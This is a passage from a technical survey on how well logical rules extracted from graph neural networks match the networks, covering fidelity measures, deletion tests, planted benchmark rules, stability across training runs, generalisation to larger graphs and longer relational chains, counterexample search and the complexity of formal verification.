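The 2024 theorem excludes only rules without negation. With negation, the A-and-B network has infinitely many sound rules. One requires an A-neighbour and no B-neighbour. Another is "x has at least two A-neighbours and no more than two B-neighbours → P(x)". In general, the rule for n requires at least n A-neighbours and allows up to 2n − 2 B-neighbours. Together, the rules for all n match the network exactly, but no finite selection of them does.

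If rules may use negation, every prediction of an ordinary GNN has at least one sound rule, because a rule can describe a node's unfolded neighbourhood completely by adding that there are no further neighbours. Such a rule may cover only nodes with identical surroundings, in which case it is useless as a summary. The 2024 result therefore shows only that ordinary networks lack sound rules that stay valid when someone adds facts, which are the rules that make Datalog convenient.

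Changing the aggregation from sum to maximum may be a better compromise than clamping weights. Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau translated maximum networks with negative weights into rules with negation. These networks can learn exceptions, and they averaged 74.5% accuracy on the 12 Freebase, NELL and WordNet benchmarks, compared with 76.8% for similar networks that use sums. Most of the difference came from one Freebase benchmark, where the maximum network scored 68.0% and the sum network 85.5%. The maximum networks did at least as well as the sum networks on every WordNet benchmark. Each benchmark result comes from a single trained network, so small differences mean little.

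Explaining one predicted fact took 8 to 37 seconds. It required 48 to 77 rules on WordNet, 85 to 747 on NELL and over 1,000 on Freebase. Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau acknowledge that so many rules are hard to interpret. Their benchmarks contain no planted rules, so the experiments don't show whether this kind of network would learn a rule such as "employed by the company unless it has closed", or only another program that fits the same data.

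## What agreement between rules and model on test data shows

Researchers who fit rules to an unrestricted network report fidelity instead of a proof. The interpretation of 95% fidelity depends on which cases make up the 5% where the rules and the network disagree, where the test cases came from, and whether the rules' atoms already contain the network's answer.

### Agreement and accuracy

If a network is right on 90% of cases and the rules agree with it on 95%, the rules' accuracy can be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on whether they disagree with the network on cases it gets right or cases it gets wrong.

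Rules can also reach high fidelity without describing the network. Suppose a network classifies 950 of 1,000 test molecules correctly, and a chemist who has never seen the network writes rules that classify all 1,000 correctly. The fidelity of those rules is 95%. But they agree with the network on none of the 50 molecules it gets wrong, while rules that describe the network should agree on most of them. Anyone with labelled test data can compute agreement on the network's errors separately, and reporting it would be good practice. GLGExplainer's formulas for BAMultiShapes are persuasive because they repeat a mistake that the network makes about graphs with all three shapes and that isn't in the labels.

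Unequal classes cause a similar problem. Suppose a network labels 50 of 1,000 molecules toxic and 950 harmless:

| Rules | Agreement on "toxic" | Agreement on "harmless" | Fidelity | Average of the two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Every molecule is harmless" | 0 of 50 | 950 of 950 | 95% | 50% |
| Rules that find most toxic molecules | 40 of 50 | 910 of 950 | 95% | 88% |

The first rule is useless but has the same fidelity as the second set. Averaging fidelity over the classes separates them, and reporting it for each class is better still. On the BBBP molecules, for example, *LogicXGNN* has a fidelity of 85.3%. Its coverage, the share of a class that the rules get right using only valid subgraphs, is 98.2% for one class and 47.9% for the other. The rules therefore fail on about half of one class, which the fidelity figure alone doesn't show. The plain average of the two coverage figures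 is 73%, so coverage and fidelity evidently count cases differently.

The network itself may favour one class. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) reports that measures of explanation quality become unreliable when a network predicts the majority class too often.

A high score for a whole rule set is also weak evidence about any one rule. If a rule covers 10 of 1,000 test nodes and is wrong about all of them, the set's score drops by only one percentage point. Cavalcante and Rocha report the share of test nodes that each rule covers, which helps readers see which rules were tested on more than a few nodes.

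### What a sample of graphs can establish

If the rules and the network disagree on a share p of all graphs from some source, the chance of finding no disagreement in n independent graphs from that source is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on p with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Test graphs, all in agreement | Upper bound on disagreement |
|---|---|
| 38 (a fifth of MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules) | 7.6% |
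| 200 (a fifth of BAMultiShapes) | 1.5% |
| 408 (a fifth of BBBP) | 0.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Perfect agreement on a small benchmark is weak evidence. If the rules disagree with the network on 10 of 200 graphs (95% fidelity), the true disagreement rate could still be about 8%.

The bound assumes that the researchers fixed the rules before looking at the test graphs. If they tried many tree depths and kept the one with the best test score, the true rate may be higher than the bound. The bound also covers only the average over graphs from the same source. A kind of molecule that makes up one in 10,000 has a 74% chance of being absent from a test set of 3,000, so the rules could be wrong about every molecule of that kind without the test showing it. In the A-and-B example, no number of test graphs would expose the unsound rule if none of them had a node with both kinds of neighbour.

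Node classification needs more care because the test cases are often nodes of a single graph. Nearby nodes share neighbours, and one heavily cited paper can affect the network's output for hundreds of others, so disagreements come in groups. In an extreme case, 3,000 test nodes might form 30 groups of 100, with the rules matching the model on either all or none of each group. Perfect agreement would then count as only 30 independent observations, and the bound would rise from 0.1% to 9.5%.

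This matters most when someone wants to apply the rules to another graph or to nodes added later. The original bound holds despite the shared neighbours if the rules will be applied only to the remaining nodes of the same fixed graph and the test nodes are a random sample of those nodes.

### Tests that delete parts of a graph

Much of the research on whether GNN explanations match the network is about explanations of single predictions, which are usually subgraphs. This research is relevant to rules because a rule's body is also a small graph, and because some methods build their atoms from such subgraphs. In this literature, "fidelity" usually means the result of a deletion test, which either removes the explanation and checks that the prediction changes, or keeps only the explanation and checks that the prediction stays the same.

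Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, point out that both versions run the network on graphs unlike any it was trained on. In MUTAG, the usual explanation for a mutagenic molecule is a nitro group, which has only two edges. A network trained only on whole molecules may give almost any output for a nitro group on its own, so that output reveals little about how the network treats nitro groups inside molecules.

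The soundness check for monotonic networks also runs the network on a rule's body alone. The unfamiliar input doesn't invalidate this check, because the result for a monotonic network also holds on larger graphs that contain the body.

Zheng and colleagues' remedy is to make smaller changes. Their version of the first test removes about 10% of the explanation's edges at random, and their version of the second keeps about 90% of the other edges. To compare the old and new measures, they took motifs that determine the labels in four datasets and damaged them by deleting some edges and adding irrelevant ones. A good score for the first test should fall steadily as the damage grows, which gives a rank correlation of −1. The table shows the correlations for two common architectures, GCN and GIN:

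| Dataset | GCN, original | GCN, new | GIN, original | GIN, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The new measure is clearly better, but with GIN on Tree-Grid both measures ranked the explanations in exactly the wrong order. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN generalises poorly on this task. Alternatively, the network may not use the motif they treat as the right answer.

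*GInX-Eval* (2023) retrains the network on graphs with edges removed, so that such graphs are no longer outside its training distribution. The drawback is that the retrained network differs from the original one, which the explanation was meant to describe.

"Deleting an edge" can mean two things. Suppose a node averages the values of three neighbours, and a test deletes the edges to two of them. If the test removes the edges from the graph and the remaining neighbour has the value 0.6, the new average is 0.6. If the test keeps the edges but sets their messages to zero, the average is 0.2. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, built one ranking of edges for each kind of deletion and scored both rankings under both kinds. They tested GCN and GATv2, two architectures in which removing an edge changes the weights of the others. In 10 of the 11 usable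 combinations of a dataset and one of these architectures, the rankings' relative scores depended on the kind of deletion, and in nine, each ranking did better under its own kind. With GIN, which adds up the neighbours' values, the two kinds gave the same results, as expected from theory. An atom such as edge(x, y) refers to an edge in the input, so the appropriate test for rules removes the edge itself.

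The choice of what to delete causes further disagreements. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that, for some networks and graphs, changing this choice can move an explanation's score across its whole range. In their experiment, one choice put the model CIGA ahead of the model LECI by 85 to 83, and another put LECI ahead by 88 to 86. These gaps are smaller than the variation between training runs, so the theorem is better evidence than the experiment.

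They also found that common deletion tests don't penalise irrelevant material. When they enlarged one model's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, a standard score barely changed (from 18 to 21 out of 100), while a score that deletes a fixed number of edges fell from 54 to 34. Ordinary fidelity for rules has the same weakness. Adding "and the molecule contains carbon" to a rule changes almost none of its outputs on organic molecules, even if the network's output doesn't depend on carbon.

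### Planted rules that the network may not use

Datasets with planted rules don't fully avoid these difficulties. The rules that generated the labels are known, but a network can learn to predict the labels in another way. Faber and colleagues raise this objection in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds that some planted answers are so easy to find that choosing a random node or edge is enough.

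BA-2Motifs is a good example. Each graph in this dataset contains either a "house" of five nodes or a ring of five nodes, attached to a random graph, and the label depends on which it is. A house has one more edge than a ring. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, noticed that the average number of neighbours per node is therefore 2.08 in every house graph and 2.00 in every ring graph. Two rules fit the data perfectly:

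- the graph contains a house → class 1
- the average number of neighbours is above 2.04 → class 1

Both rules have 100% fidelity to any network that classifies these graphs correctly, so fidelity cannot show which rule the network follows. Testing the network on a ring graph with one extra edge elsewhere could show this, because the second rule puts that graph in class 1 and the first doesn't. Two of the other three datasets that Fontanesi and colleagues examined had the same flaw.

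Fontanesi and colleagues trained three architectures, all of which reached 100% accuracy on all four datasets, and used explanation tools to find out which nodes mattered. On a dataset where the planted motif is a grid, the important nodes in one network matched the grid perfectly, with a score of 1.0, and the nodes with many neighbours less well, at 0.73. In a network with a second architecture, the scores were 0.81 for the grid and 1.0 for the nodes with many neighbours. They conclude that the second architecture learned to use the average number of neighbours while the other two learned the motifs. One result on BA-2Motifs doesn't fit this conclusion, because a network that supposedly used the motif matched the nodes with many neighbours better, by 0.97 to 0.84. The explanation tools may also be wrong, but it is plausible that equally accurate networks can work differently.

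A network may also use only part of a planted pattern. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that for several kinds of node in a similar dataset, a square or a triangle from the house led to the correct prediction almost as reliably as the whole house.

So unless the network follows a planted rule, recovering that rule is not evidence that a method describes the network. Soundness tests of planted rules avoid this problem because they check each rule against the network itself.

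### Explanations that carry the answer

Self-explaining GNNs are meant to make such checks unnecessary. An extractor picks out a subgraph, which serves as the explanation, and a classifier predicts the class from that subgraph alone. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows how this approach can fail completely.

In one example, each graph has many red and blue nodes, one green node and one violet node. The correct class is 1 if there are more blue nodes than red ones, and 0 otherwise. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then passes the classifier only the violet node if there are more blue nodes, and only the green node if not. The classifier predicts 1 when it receives violet and 0 when it receives green. Every prediction is correct, but each explanation is a single node that appears in every graph and has nothing to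 do with the class. Several published designs can provably reach the best possible accuracy in this way.

A rule fitted to these explanations would be "the explanation contains the violet node → class 1", with 100% fidelity. A reader learns nothing from it about red and blue nodes and can't apply it without first running the extractor. The atoms in Cavalcante and Rocha's method carry a milder form of this risk, because they also depend on the network's prediction. A simple safeguard is to use only atoms that a reader can evaluate from the input graph alone.

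Azzolin and colleagues then trained three kinds of self-explaining network to give irrelevant explanations on purpose, mostly with little or no loss of accuracy. They counted how often various tests rejected these explanations. The table gives the lowest and highest rejection rates, in per cent, across the three kinds of network. EST is their own test, which adds parts of the input back to the explanation and measures whether the prediction changes.

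| Data | Keep only the explanation | Delete the explanation | Delete random edges outside it | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | 12–32 | 15–27 | 0–11 | 48–49 |
| Images of digits | 65–93 | 38–58 | 99 | 100 |
| Molecules (MUTAG) | 21–70 | 4–5 | 70–75 | 94–97 |
| Film reviews | 8–51 | 9–44 | 4–14 | 49–62 |

EST is the most dependable of the four, but it still missed about half of the bad explanations on two datasets. It can also reject good ones, because the graphs it constructs may differ from those the network was trained on.

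Ordinary training can produce the same failure, but doesn't always. One network trained this way was 98.9% accurate on the red and blue data, yet EST rejected 87% of its explanations. Another kind of network gave sensible explanations for the images of digits, and EST rejected only 2% of them.

### Whether another training run gives the same rules

Because training starts from random weights, two runs can produce equally accurate networks that compute different things. In the red and blue example, another run could swap the green and violet nodes without changing any predictions. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models of nearly equal accuracy relied on different mechanisms, and other work in which explanations became more stable with more training data.

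The results for graph networks vary widely. *GRAFT* (2026) lists the input features a network relies on most and compares the lists from different training runs. It measures their overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list. The overlap was 0.90 for GCNs on the Cora citation data but only 0.11 for networks with attention on CiteSeer, another citation dataset. Lists from different architectures also had low overlap.

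Geng and colleagues measured how consistently the same subgraphs appeared in explanations from three runs. On the Mutagenicity dataset, consistency was 67% for LogicXGNN, 40% for GLGExplainer and 38% for GraphTrail. On BBBP, it was 60% for LogicXGNN and 20% for GraphTrail, while GLGExplainer found no rules. Even with LogicXGNN, the most stable method, a good part of the explanation therefore changed between runs.

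Such changes can also come from the extraction method. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023) ran GNNExplainer, a popular tool for explaining single predictions, several times on the same network. The overlap between runs was about 0.5, which means that two explanations of equal size share about two thirds of their content. Their measured quality hardly changed, so a good score did not show that an explanation was the only good one. To separate the two causes, researchers need to repeat the extraction on one network and also retrain the network several times. Di Mauro and colleagues trained ten networks at each depth and treated the training runs, not the test graphs, as the independent observations. This is good practice because even a thousand test graphs give very little information about what the next trained network will learn, though they give a lot about the one being tested.

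Stability across runs is not evidence that the rules match the model either. *GRAFT* illustrates this with a baseline that ignores the network and picks the most frequent features in the data, and whose overlap between runs is always 1.00. Retraining a GNN on a knowledge graph would likewise not change the rules that AnyBURL learns directly from that graph.

If two accurate networks yield different rules, each set may still describe its own network correctly, but it would be a mistake to treat either set as a discovery about molecules or citations. Rules that reappear in many training runs are more likely to reflect real patterns in those domains, though they still need testing against the data.

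### When the population is fixed

Users of surrogates need the rules to agree with the network only on the graphs they will meet, and this is easiest to check when those graphs form a fixed population. Suppose a company uses a network to screen two million known compounds and wants rules that make the same decisions. If the rules agree with the network on all 3,000 compounds in a random sample, the company can be 95% confident that they disagree on no more than about 2,000 of the two million. A proof that covered every possible graph, including molecules that cannot exist, would add little practical value. If the network takes little compute to run, the company can compare the two on all two million compounds and count the disagreements exactly.

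This defence of surrogates is convincing when the aim is to reproduce decisions. On the BA-2Motifs graphs, the house rule and the average-neighbours rule would do that equally well, whichever one the network follows. The difference matters when someone asks what would change a decision. For example, a rejected loan applicant may ask whether closing an account would help. The answer depends on how the network would classify a graph that isn't in the bank's records, and two rule sets that agree with the network on every past application can predict opposite outcomes for that graph.

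## Whether recovered rules still hold on graphs unlike the training data

Rules that match a network's predictions on one collection of graphs can fail to match them on different graphs, such as ones that are larger, come from another laboratory, or need longer chains of reasoning. If the rules give wrong answers on the new graphs, the network may be making the same mistakes or may still be right.

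### What can happen when the data change

Suppose that a molecule is toxic exactly when it contains a nitro group. In the training data, half of the molecules contain one, and by coincidence the same molecules also contain bromine and sulphur, which the others lack. A network could rely on any of the three features and classify every training molecule correctly, and so could a rule. In a new collection, each feature occurs in half of the molecules, independently of the other two:

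| Network relies on | Rule mentions | Network's accuracy | Rule's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro group | Nitro group | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bromine | Bromine | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Nitro group | Bromine | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Bromine | Nitro group | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Bromine | Sulphur | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the rule and the network both use the nitro group, both still predict toxicity correctly on molecules where nitro and bromine no longer occur together. If both use bromine, both fail on those molecules, though the rule still describes the network correctly. If one uses nitro and the other uses bromine, the rule is wrong about the network, even when it is always right about toxicity. The error didn't show on the training data because the two features occurred together there.

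Separating these cases requires running the rule and the network on the same new graphs and comparing their outputs on each graph. Testing the rule alone is not enough, because a bromine rule scores 50% whatever the network does. Measuring the accuracy of both is not enough either, because a network that relies on bromine has the same accuracy as a bromine rule and a sulphur rule, but only the bromine rule describes it. Comparing outputs needs no labels, so a user can do it as soon as new graphs arrive.

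Researchers rarely test recovered rules on graphs unlike the training data. When they extract rules, they usually test on a random part of the same dataset, and in most papers on changed data, they test a network without extracting rules from it.

If a rule is proven sound for a network, the network will predict whatever the rule derives on any graph, including graphs unlike the training data. On a Freebase benchmark, Morris and Horrocks found an average of 29 sound rules with empty bodies, which derive their conclusions whatever the facts are. The network will therefore make those predictions on every other graph too, even where they are false.

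### New entities with familiar relations

The usual "inductive" benchmarks for link prediction, taken from Freebase, WordNet and NELL, use one set of entities for training and another for testing. This is a mild test, because a GNN that starts from the facts alone doesn't use entity names. Khalid and Schockaert (2024), in *Systematic Relational Reasoning With Epistemic Graph Neural Networks*, point out that inference chains in these benchmarks also have the same length in the training and test graphs.

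In one of the few side-by-side comparisons on benchmarks of this kind, Tena Cucala and colleagues replaced their monotonic networks with short sound rules, and recall on the test graphs fell by only 1.6% on average. This is good evidence that those rules carry over to new entities, but little evidence about harder changes. NBFNet, for example, ranks the right answer in its top ten against 50 false answers for 89% to 95% of queries on the WordNet versions, yet it does badly when chains get longer.

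### Larger graphs and more neighbours

Suppose a two-layer network counts a node's A-neighbours, calls the number a, and computes

score = a − 2 × ReLU(a − 5)

Suppose a network scores each node by a, its number of A-neighbours, and predicts P if the score is at least 1. Up to five A-neighbours, the score equals a. Each further A-neighbour lowers it by 1, so it reaches 1 at nine and 0 at ten. The rule edge(x, y) ∧ A(y) → P(x) therefore agrees with the network on every graph in which no node has more than nine A-neighbours. At ten, the rule still predicts P but the network does not. If the training nodes have at most five neighbours, this network gives the same scores on the training data as one that just counts A-neighbours.

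*From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a very wide range of tasks, some GNN fits the training graphs perfectly but fails on the test graphs. The proof describes a node's surroundings by its d-pattern, which holds the same information as its neighbourhood unfolded into a tree of depth d. The 1-pattern, for example, is the node's label and the number of its neighbours with each label. Nodes with the same d-pattern therefore get the same output from any GNN with d layers. If a d-layer GNN can solve a graph-level task, and every test graph contains some d-pattern that never occurs in training, then some GNN with at most d + 3 layers is perfect on the training graphs but has arbitrarily large error on the test graphs.

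Like the network's output for a node, the label given by a tree-shaped rule or a rule that counts neighbours depends only on the node's d-pattern, provided the rule looks no further than d steps. If such rules agree with the network on one node, they must agree on every node with the same pattern, in every graph. A user can therefore check which nodes in a new graph have patterns that occurred in the tests, and the test results still apply to those nodes. This check doesn't work for networks that classify whole graphs, since these combine the values of all the nodes.

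Patterns absent from the training data can be very common. If every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link, doubling the number of nodes doubles the average number of neighbours. Yehudai and colleagues note that a large random graph of this kind and one with twice as many nodes will almost certainly have no patterns in common.

Yehudai and colleagues also tested whether training finds such bad networks. They labelled random graphs with the outputs of a "teacher" network and trained a "student" of the same type on those labels, so some choice of weights is right for graphs of every size. The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes, and each pair of nodes had a 30% chance of being linked. The students fitted these graphs almost perfectly, but their errors grew as the test graphs grew to 150 nodes. When the researchers lowered the chance of a link to keep the number of neighbours constant, the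 students did much better, so the number of neighbours evidently mattered more than the size of the graph.

They also trained networks on the smaller half of the graphs in seven real datasets and tested them on the largest 10%. The distance in the table measures how much the patterns of small and large graphs differ, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (no overlap).

| Dataset | Distance | Accuracy on small graphs (%) | Accuracy on large graphs (%) |
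|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | 1.00 | 56.5 | 41.1 |
| Twitch | 1.00 | 69.7 | 60.5 |
| IMDB | 0.99 | 63.2 | 55.9 |
| Proteins | 0.48 | 75.4 | 76.0 |
| NCI1 | 0.16 | 75.5 | 65.9 |
| NCI109 | 0.16 | 78.4 | 68.9 |
| D&D | 0.15 | 71.1 | 76.3 |

Accuracy fell on five of the seven datasets, but the distance doesn't predict the losses well. Accuracy fell by almost ten points on NCI1, where the distance was small, but didn't fall on Proteins, where it was larger. Accuracy on Deezer was worse than guessing between two classes, so the mix of classes may also differ between small and large graphs. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) mentions differences in features such as average cycle length as another possible cause, drawing on work on biological graphs.

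These experiments tested only the networks, not rules recovered from them. NCI1 would be a good dataset for testing the rules as well, because Geng and colleagues have already tested LogicXGNN on it. Fitting the rules to small molecules and comparing them with the network on large ones would show whether the rules lose accuracy when the network does.

*GraphUniverse* (2025) also tested only networks, not recovered rules, but it reports a failure that is more relevant to rules. Networks trained to assign nodes to communities on graphs with 50 to 200 nodes lost only about 2% on graphs with up to 700 nodes. When the task was counting triangles, however, the GIN architecture did well at the training sizes and failed on larger graphs. A standard message-passing network can't detect triangles in general, so GIN had probably learned to use a feature that tends to occur with them, such as the number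 of neighbours. A rule about triangles could therefore have matched GIN's outputs well on the small graphs without describing what GIN had learned.

Sometimes a network does provably generalise to every size. Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, study networks whose output changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two inputs, for a suitable measure of distance. If the target has the same property, every possible input lies within r of a training example, and the network's error on the training examples is at most e, then its error anywhere is at most

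e + 2 × L × r

A network trained to imitate Bellman–Ford, an algorithm that finds shortest paths by repeatedly taking the minimum over neighbours, can remain accurate on graphs of any size. For K steps of the algorithm, a specially constructed training set of only K + 1 graphs is enough. If a K-layer network with minimum aggregation brings a suitable training loss on this set within ε of its lowest possible value, for an ε below ½, it computes every K-step distance x with an error of at most ε(x + 1). In one experiment, the error was 0.0035 on graphs with 64 nodes and 0.0030 on graphs with 1,024.

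An explicit algorithm accurately describes such a network even on graphs far outside the training data. But the guarantee requires a known target, a marked starting node and specially chosen training graphs, and Wittig and colleagues do not prove that ordinary training reaches a low enough loss. The theorem also does not cover networks that sum over unlimited numbers of neighbours. A node can always have more neighbours than any training node had, so no finite training set contains a close match for every input.

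### Longer chains of relations

In the benchmark that *CLUTRR* (2019) introduced, a model sees a graph of family relations and has to work out how two people are related. Khalid and Schockaert trained models on chains of two to four relations and tested them on longer ones, taking the figures for GAT, NCRL and R5 from earlier papers. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Model | 5 relations | 7 relations | 10 relations |
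|---|---|---|---|
| R-GCN | 97 | 60 | 45 |
| NBFNet | 83 | 58 | 53 |
| GAT | 99 | 80 | 68 |
| Edge Transformer | 99 | 99 | 92 |
| EpiGNN | 99 | 99 | 98 |
| NCRL | 100 | 98 | 97 |
| R5 | 99 | 99 | 98 |

NCRL, from *Neural Compositional Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2023), and *R5* (2022) learn to combine two neighbouring relations into one and repeat this step, so a longer chain takes more steps. EpiGNN, Khalid and Schockaert's GNN, does something close to this by design. Each node's vector must be a probability distribution over its possible relations to the starting person. Without that constraint, average accuracy fell from 99% to 36%.

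Khalid and Schockaert suggest that ordinary GNNs fail partly because they have to combine relations in order from the start. In the chain father, father, brother, daughter, brother, mother, the first four steps lead to a daughter of the grandfather's brother, a relation that may never have occurred in training. Someone who starts from the second relation instead finds that the last person is the father's aunt, and adding the first relation makes her a great-aunt.

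They did not extract rules from any of the GNNs, but someone could fit composition rules to the R-GCN on short chains, where the rules and the network are both nearly always right. Applied repeatedly, correct rules would answer every ten-relation question correctly. The network answers only about 45% of them correctly, so the two would agree on about 45%. Checking only the rules' accuracy would not reveal that they no longer described the network. Most of the guarantees for extracted rules don't cover this situation, because they involve only one round of rule application.

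*When No Paths Lead to Rome* (Das, Peñaloza and colleagues, 2025) presents NoRA, a benchmark in which the answer can also depend on facts that lie off the path between the two entities. Suppose John is Mary's child, lives in Rome and goes to school with Eve. In NoRA's world, people with schoolmates are underage, and underage children live where their parents live, so Mary lives in Rome. This inference requires the fact about Eve, but a chain rule from Mary through John to Rome leaves it out.

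The training questions needed at most six inference steps and two off-path facts. The table gives the percentage of test questions for which a model predicted exactly the right set of relations:

| Model | Similar questions | More than six steps | Three or more off-path facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Transformer | 90.0 | 49.3 | 3.7 |
| NBFNet | 57.6 | 53.1 | 0.9 |
| R-GCN | 34.7 | 67.2 | 3.2 |

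R-GCN seems to do better on longer derivations, but Das and colleagues found that randomly generated questions with many steps tend to be easier in other ways. When they held two other kinds of difficulty constant, the Edge Transformer's accuracy fell from over 80% at four steps to between 20% and 60% at six. A test set meant to vary one property of the graphs usually varies several, which makes both good and bad results hard to interpret. Das and colleagues also didn't extract rules from the models they tested.

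### Changed correlations

Researchers distinguish covariate shift, in which the graphs change but their relation to the labels stays the same, from concept shift, in which that relation changes. Only a change in the graphs can change how often recovered rules agree with the network, because agreement doesn't depend on the labels. Suppose a bank's applicants stay the same but a recession changes which of them repay their loans. The network and the rules both become less accurate, but they agree as often as before.

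In the molecule example, the separation happens because bromine no longer accompanies the nitro group. The nearest real evidence comes from NoRA. Some of its questions contain ambiguous facts, such as that Bob lives in either Paris or Rome, and a model has to rule out one possibility to get the answer. Among questions that need many inference steps for the number of people involved, one version of the Edge Transformer answered 78.5% of those from the ambiguous set correctly, while a version trained and tested without ambiguity answered 5.6%, even though ambiguity should make questions harder. Das and colleagues found that the models were using shortcuts to solve most of the ambiguous questions. The intended rules could have high fidelity to such a model and still describe reasoning that it doesn't do.

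Some training methods try to prevent this by making a network rely only on the part of the graph that causes the label. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* notes that these methods need causal assumptions that later work has challenged, and that the ranking of methods reverses between covariate and concept shift.

### Searching for a graph that breaks the rules

A fixed test set covers only the changes its designers thought of. Another approach is to search for graphs on which the rules and the network disagree. Trying every graph is infeasible even for small ones, since eight entities and one relation allow 2⁶⁴ possible graphs, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. For R-GCN, Morris and colleagues didn't need to search, because they could prove from a network's weights that certain rules are unsound.

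*Project Auto-World* (2026) describes a guided search for graphs with at most eight entities. A short program builds each graph one edge at a time by scoring random candidates and adding the best. A language model repeatedly rewrites the program, and the system favours versions whose graphs make an Edge Transformer assign low probabilities to facts that follow from NoRA's rules. In one graph with five people, the rules imply that one person is another's grandfather, but every network in one of the analyses got this wrong.

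Training on the difficult graphs only partly helped. One network was trained on graphs from a program that the language model Claude wrote, which generates graphs starting from a few family templates. The network correctly answered 98% of new questions from that program but 1% of questions from another program. A different network, trained on a broad mixture of sources and then on further graphs from the search, scored 86% to 87% on graphs from earlier searches and 57% on graphs from a program that a coding agent had written to defeat Edge Transformers.

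The rules in these experiments were used to generate the data, not extracted from the network. But the search needs only a rule set and a model, so it could also test extracted rules. In each graph it found, the rules would derive something that the network doesn't predict. To find predictions that the rules miss, the search would have to favour graphs where the network predicts something that the rules don't derive.

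Work on recurrent networks, which read sequences one symbol at a time, goes further by using counterexamples to build the description. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) describe a network with a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states as it reads. They use the learning algorithm L*, which relies on queries about whether the network accepts a particular string and whether a candidate automaton matches the network on all strings. Suppose a network rejects any string with three b's in a row. After trying only strings of one or two letters, L* may produce an automaton that accepts everything. The counterexample bbb shows that this automaton is wrong, and L* adds the states needed to count consecutive b's.

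Running the network gives its output on one string at a time. To compare the automaton L* proposes with the network on all strings, Weiss and colleagues divide the network's internal states into finitely many groups, which gives a second, approximate automaton. If the two automata disagree on a string, the method runs the network on it. Either the proposed automaton was wrong and the string becomes a counterexample for L*, or the groups were too coarse and the method divides them further. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) applies the idea to transformers and describes exact comparison as generally intractable. The proposed automaton may still be wrong even if the approximate comparison finds no difference.

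The same loop could improve rules for GNNs, but it might never finish. In the small LogicXGNN example, the rule "some node has exactly two neighbours → class 1" fails on a star with three arms. Adding that star to the data produces a new atom for its centre, but the corrected rules then fail on a star with four arms. The network also puts every larger star in class 1, so each correction leads to another counterexample. The loop can end only if the rule language can express what the network computes.

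### Checking every graph at once

Formal verification tries to prove that a network has some property on all permitted inputs. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025) gives examples for a network that labels power plants as essential. One is to check whether the network labels every plant with over a thousand users as essential, which would make the rule "over a thousand users → essential" sound. Another is to check whether every plant it labels as essential has at least three substations, which would make the rule "at least three substations → essential" complete.

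The standard test problem is satisfiability, which asks whether a given network accepts any node of any graph. It is closely related to completeness, because the empty rule set is complete exactly when the network never predicts anything. An overview in *Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard* (Sälzer, 2026) shows that the difficulty depends heavily on the network. In this table, "readout" is a sum over all nodes of the graph, and truncated ReLU also lowers values above 1 to 1.

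| Network | Permitted graphs | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, ReLU | Any size, finite set of labels | Undecidable |
| Sum and readout in the same layer, truncated ReLU | Any size, finite set of labels | Undecidable |
| Sum, truncated ReLU | Any size, finite set of labels | PSPACE-complete |
| Monotonic, maximum or sum, ReLU | Any size, yes-or-no labels | Decidable |
| Sum, finite-precision numbers | Any size | PSPACE-complete |
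| Sum and readout, finite-precision numbers | Any size | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Sum, truncated ReLU | At most three neighbours, any fractions as labels | NEXPTIME-complete |

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every network of that type. A PSPACE-complete problem can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, but the known algorithms can take exponential time. NEXPTIME-complete problems provably have no algorithm that is fast in all cases.

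Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, show that verification is undecidable for networks that classify whole graphs. They start from a classic puzzle, which is to decide whether one can line up pairs from a given list of word pairs, with repeats allowed, so that the first words and the second words spell the same text. No algorithm solves every instance. For each list, Sälzer and Lange construct a GNN that outputs 0 on some graph exactly when the puzzle has a solution. An algorithm that could verify all such networks would therefore solve the puzzle. They also prove that verification is possible for networks that classify nodes if each node's number of neighbours has a fixed limit.

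Because of undecidability, no general tool can take any sum network with ReLU, and any set of rules for it, and always report correctly whether they match. Proofs about individual networks are still possible, such as the proofs that particular R-GCN outputs have no sound Datalog rule.

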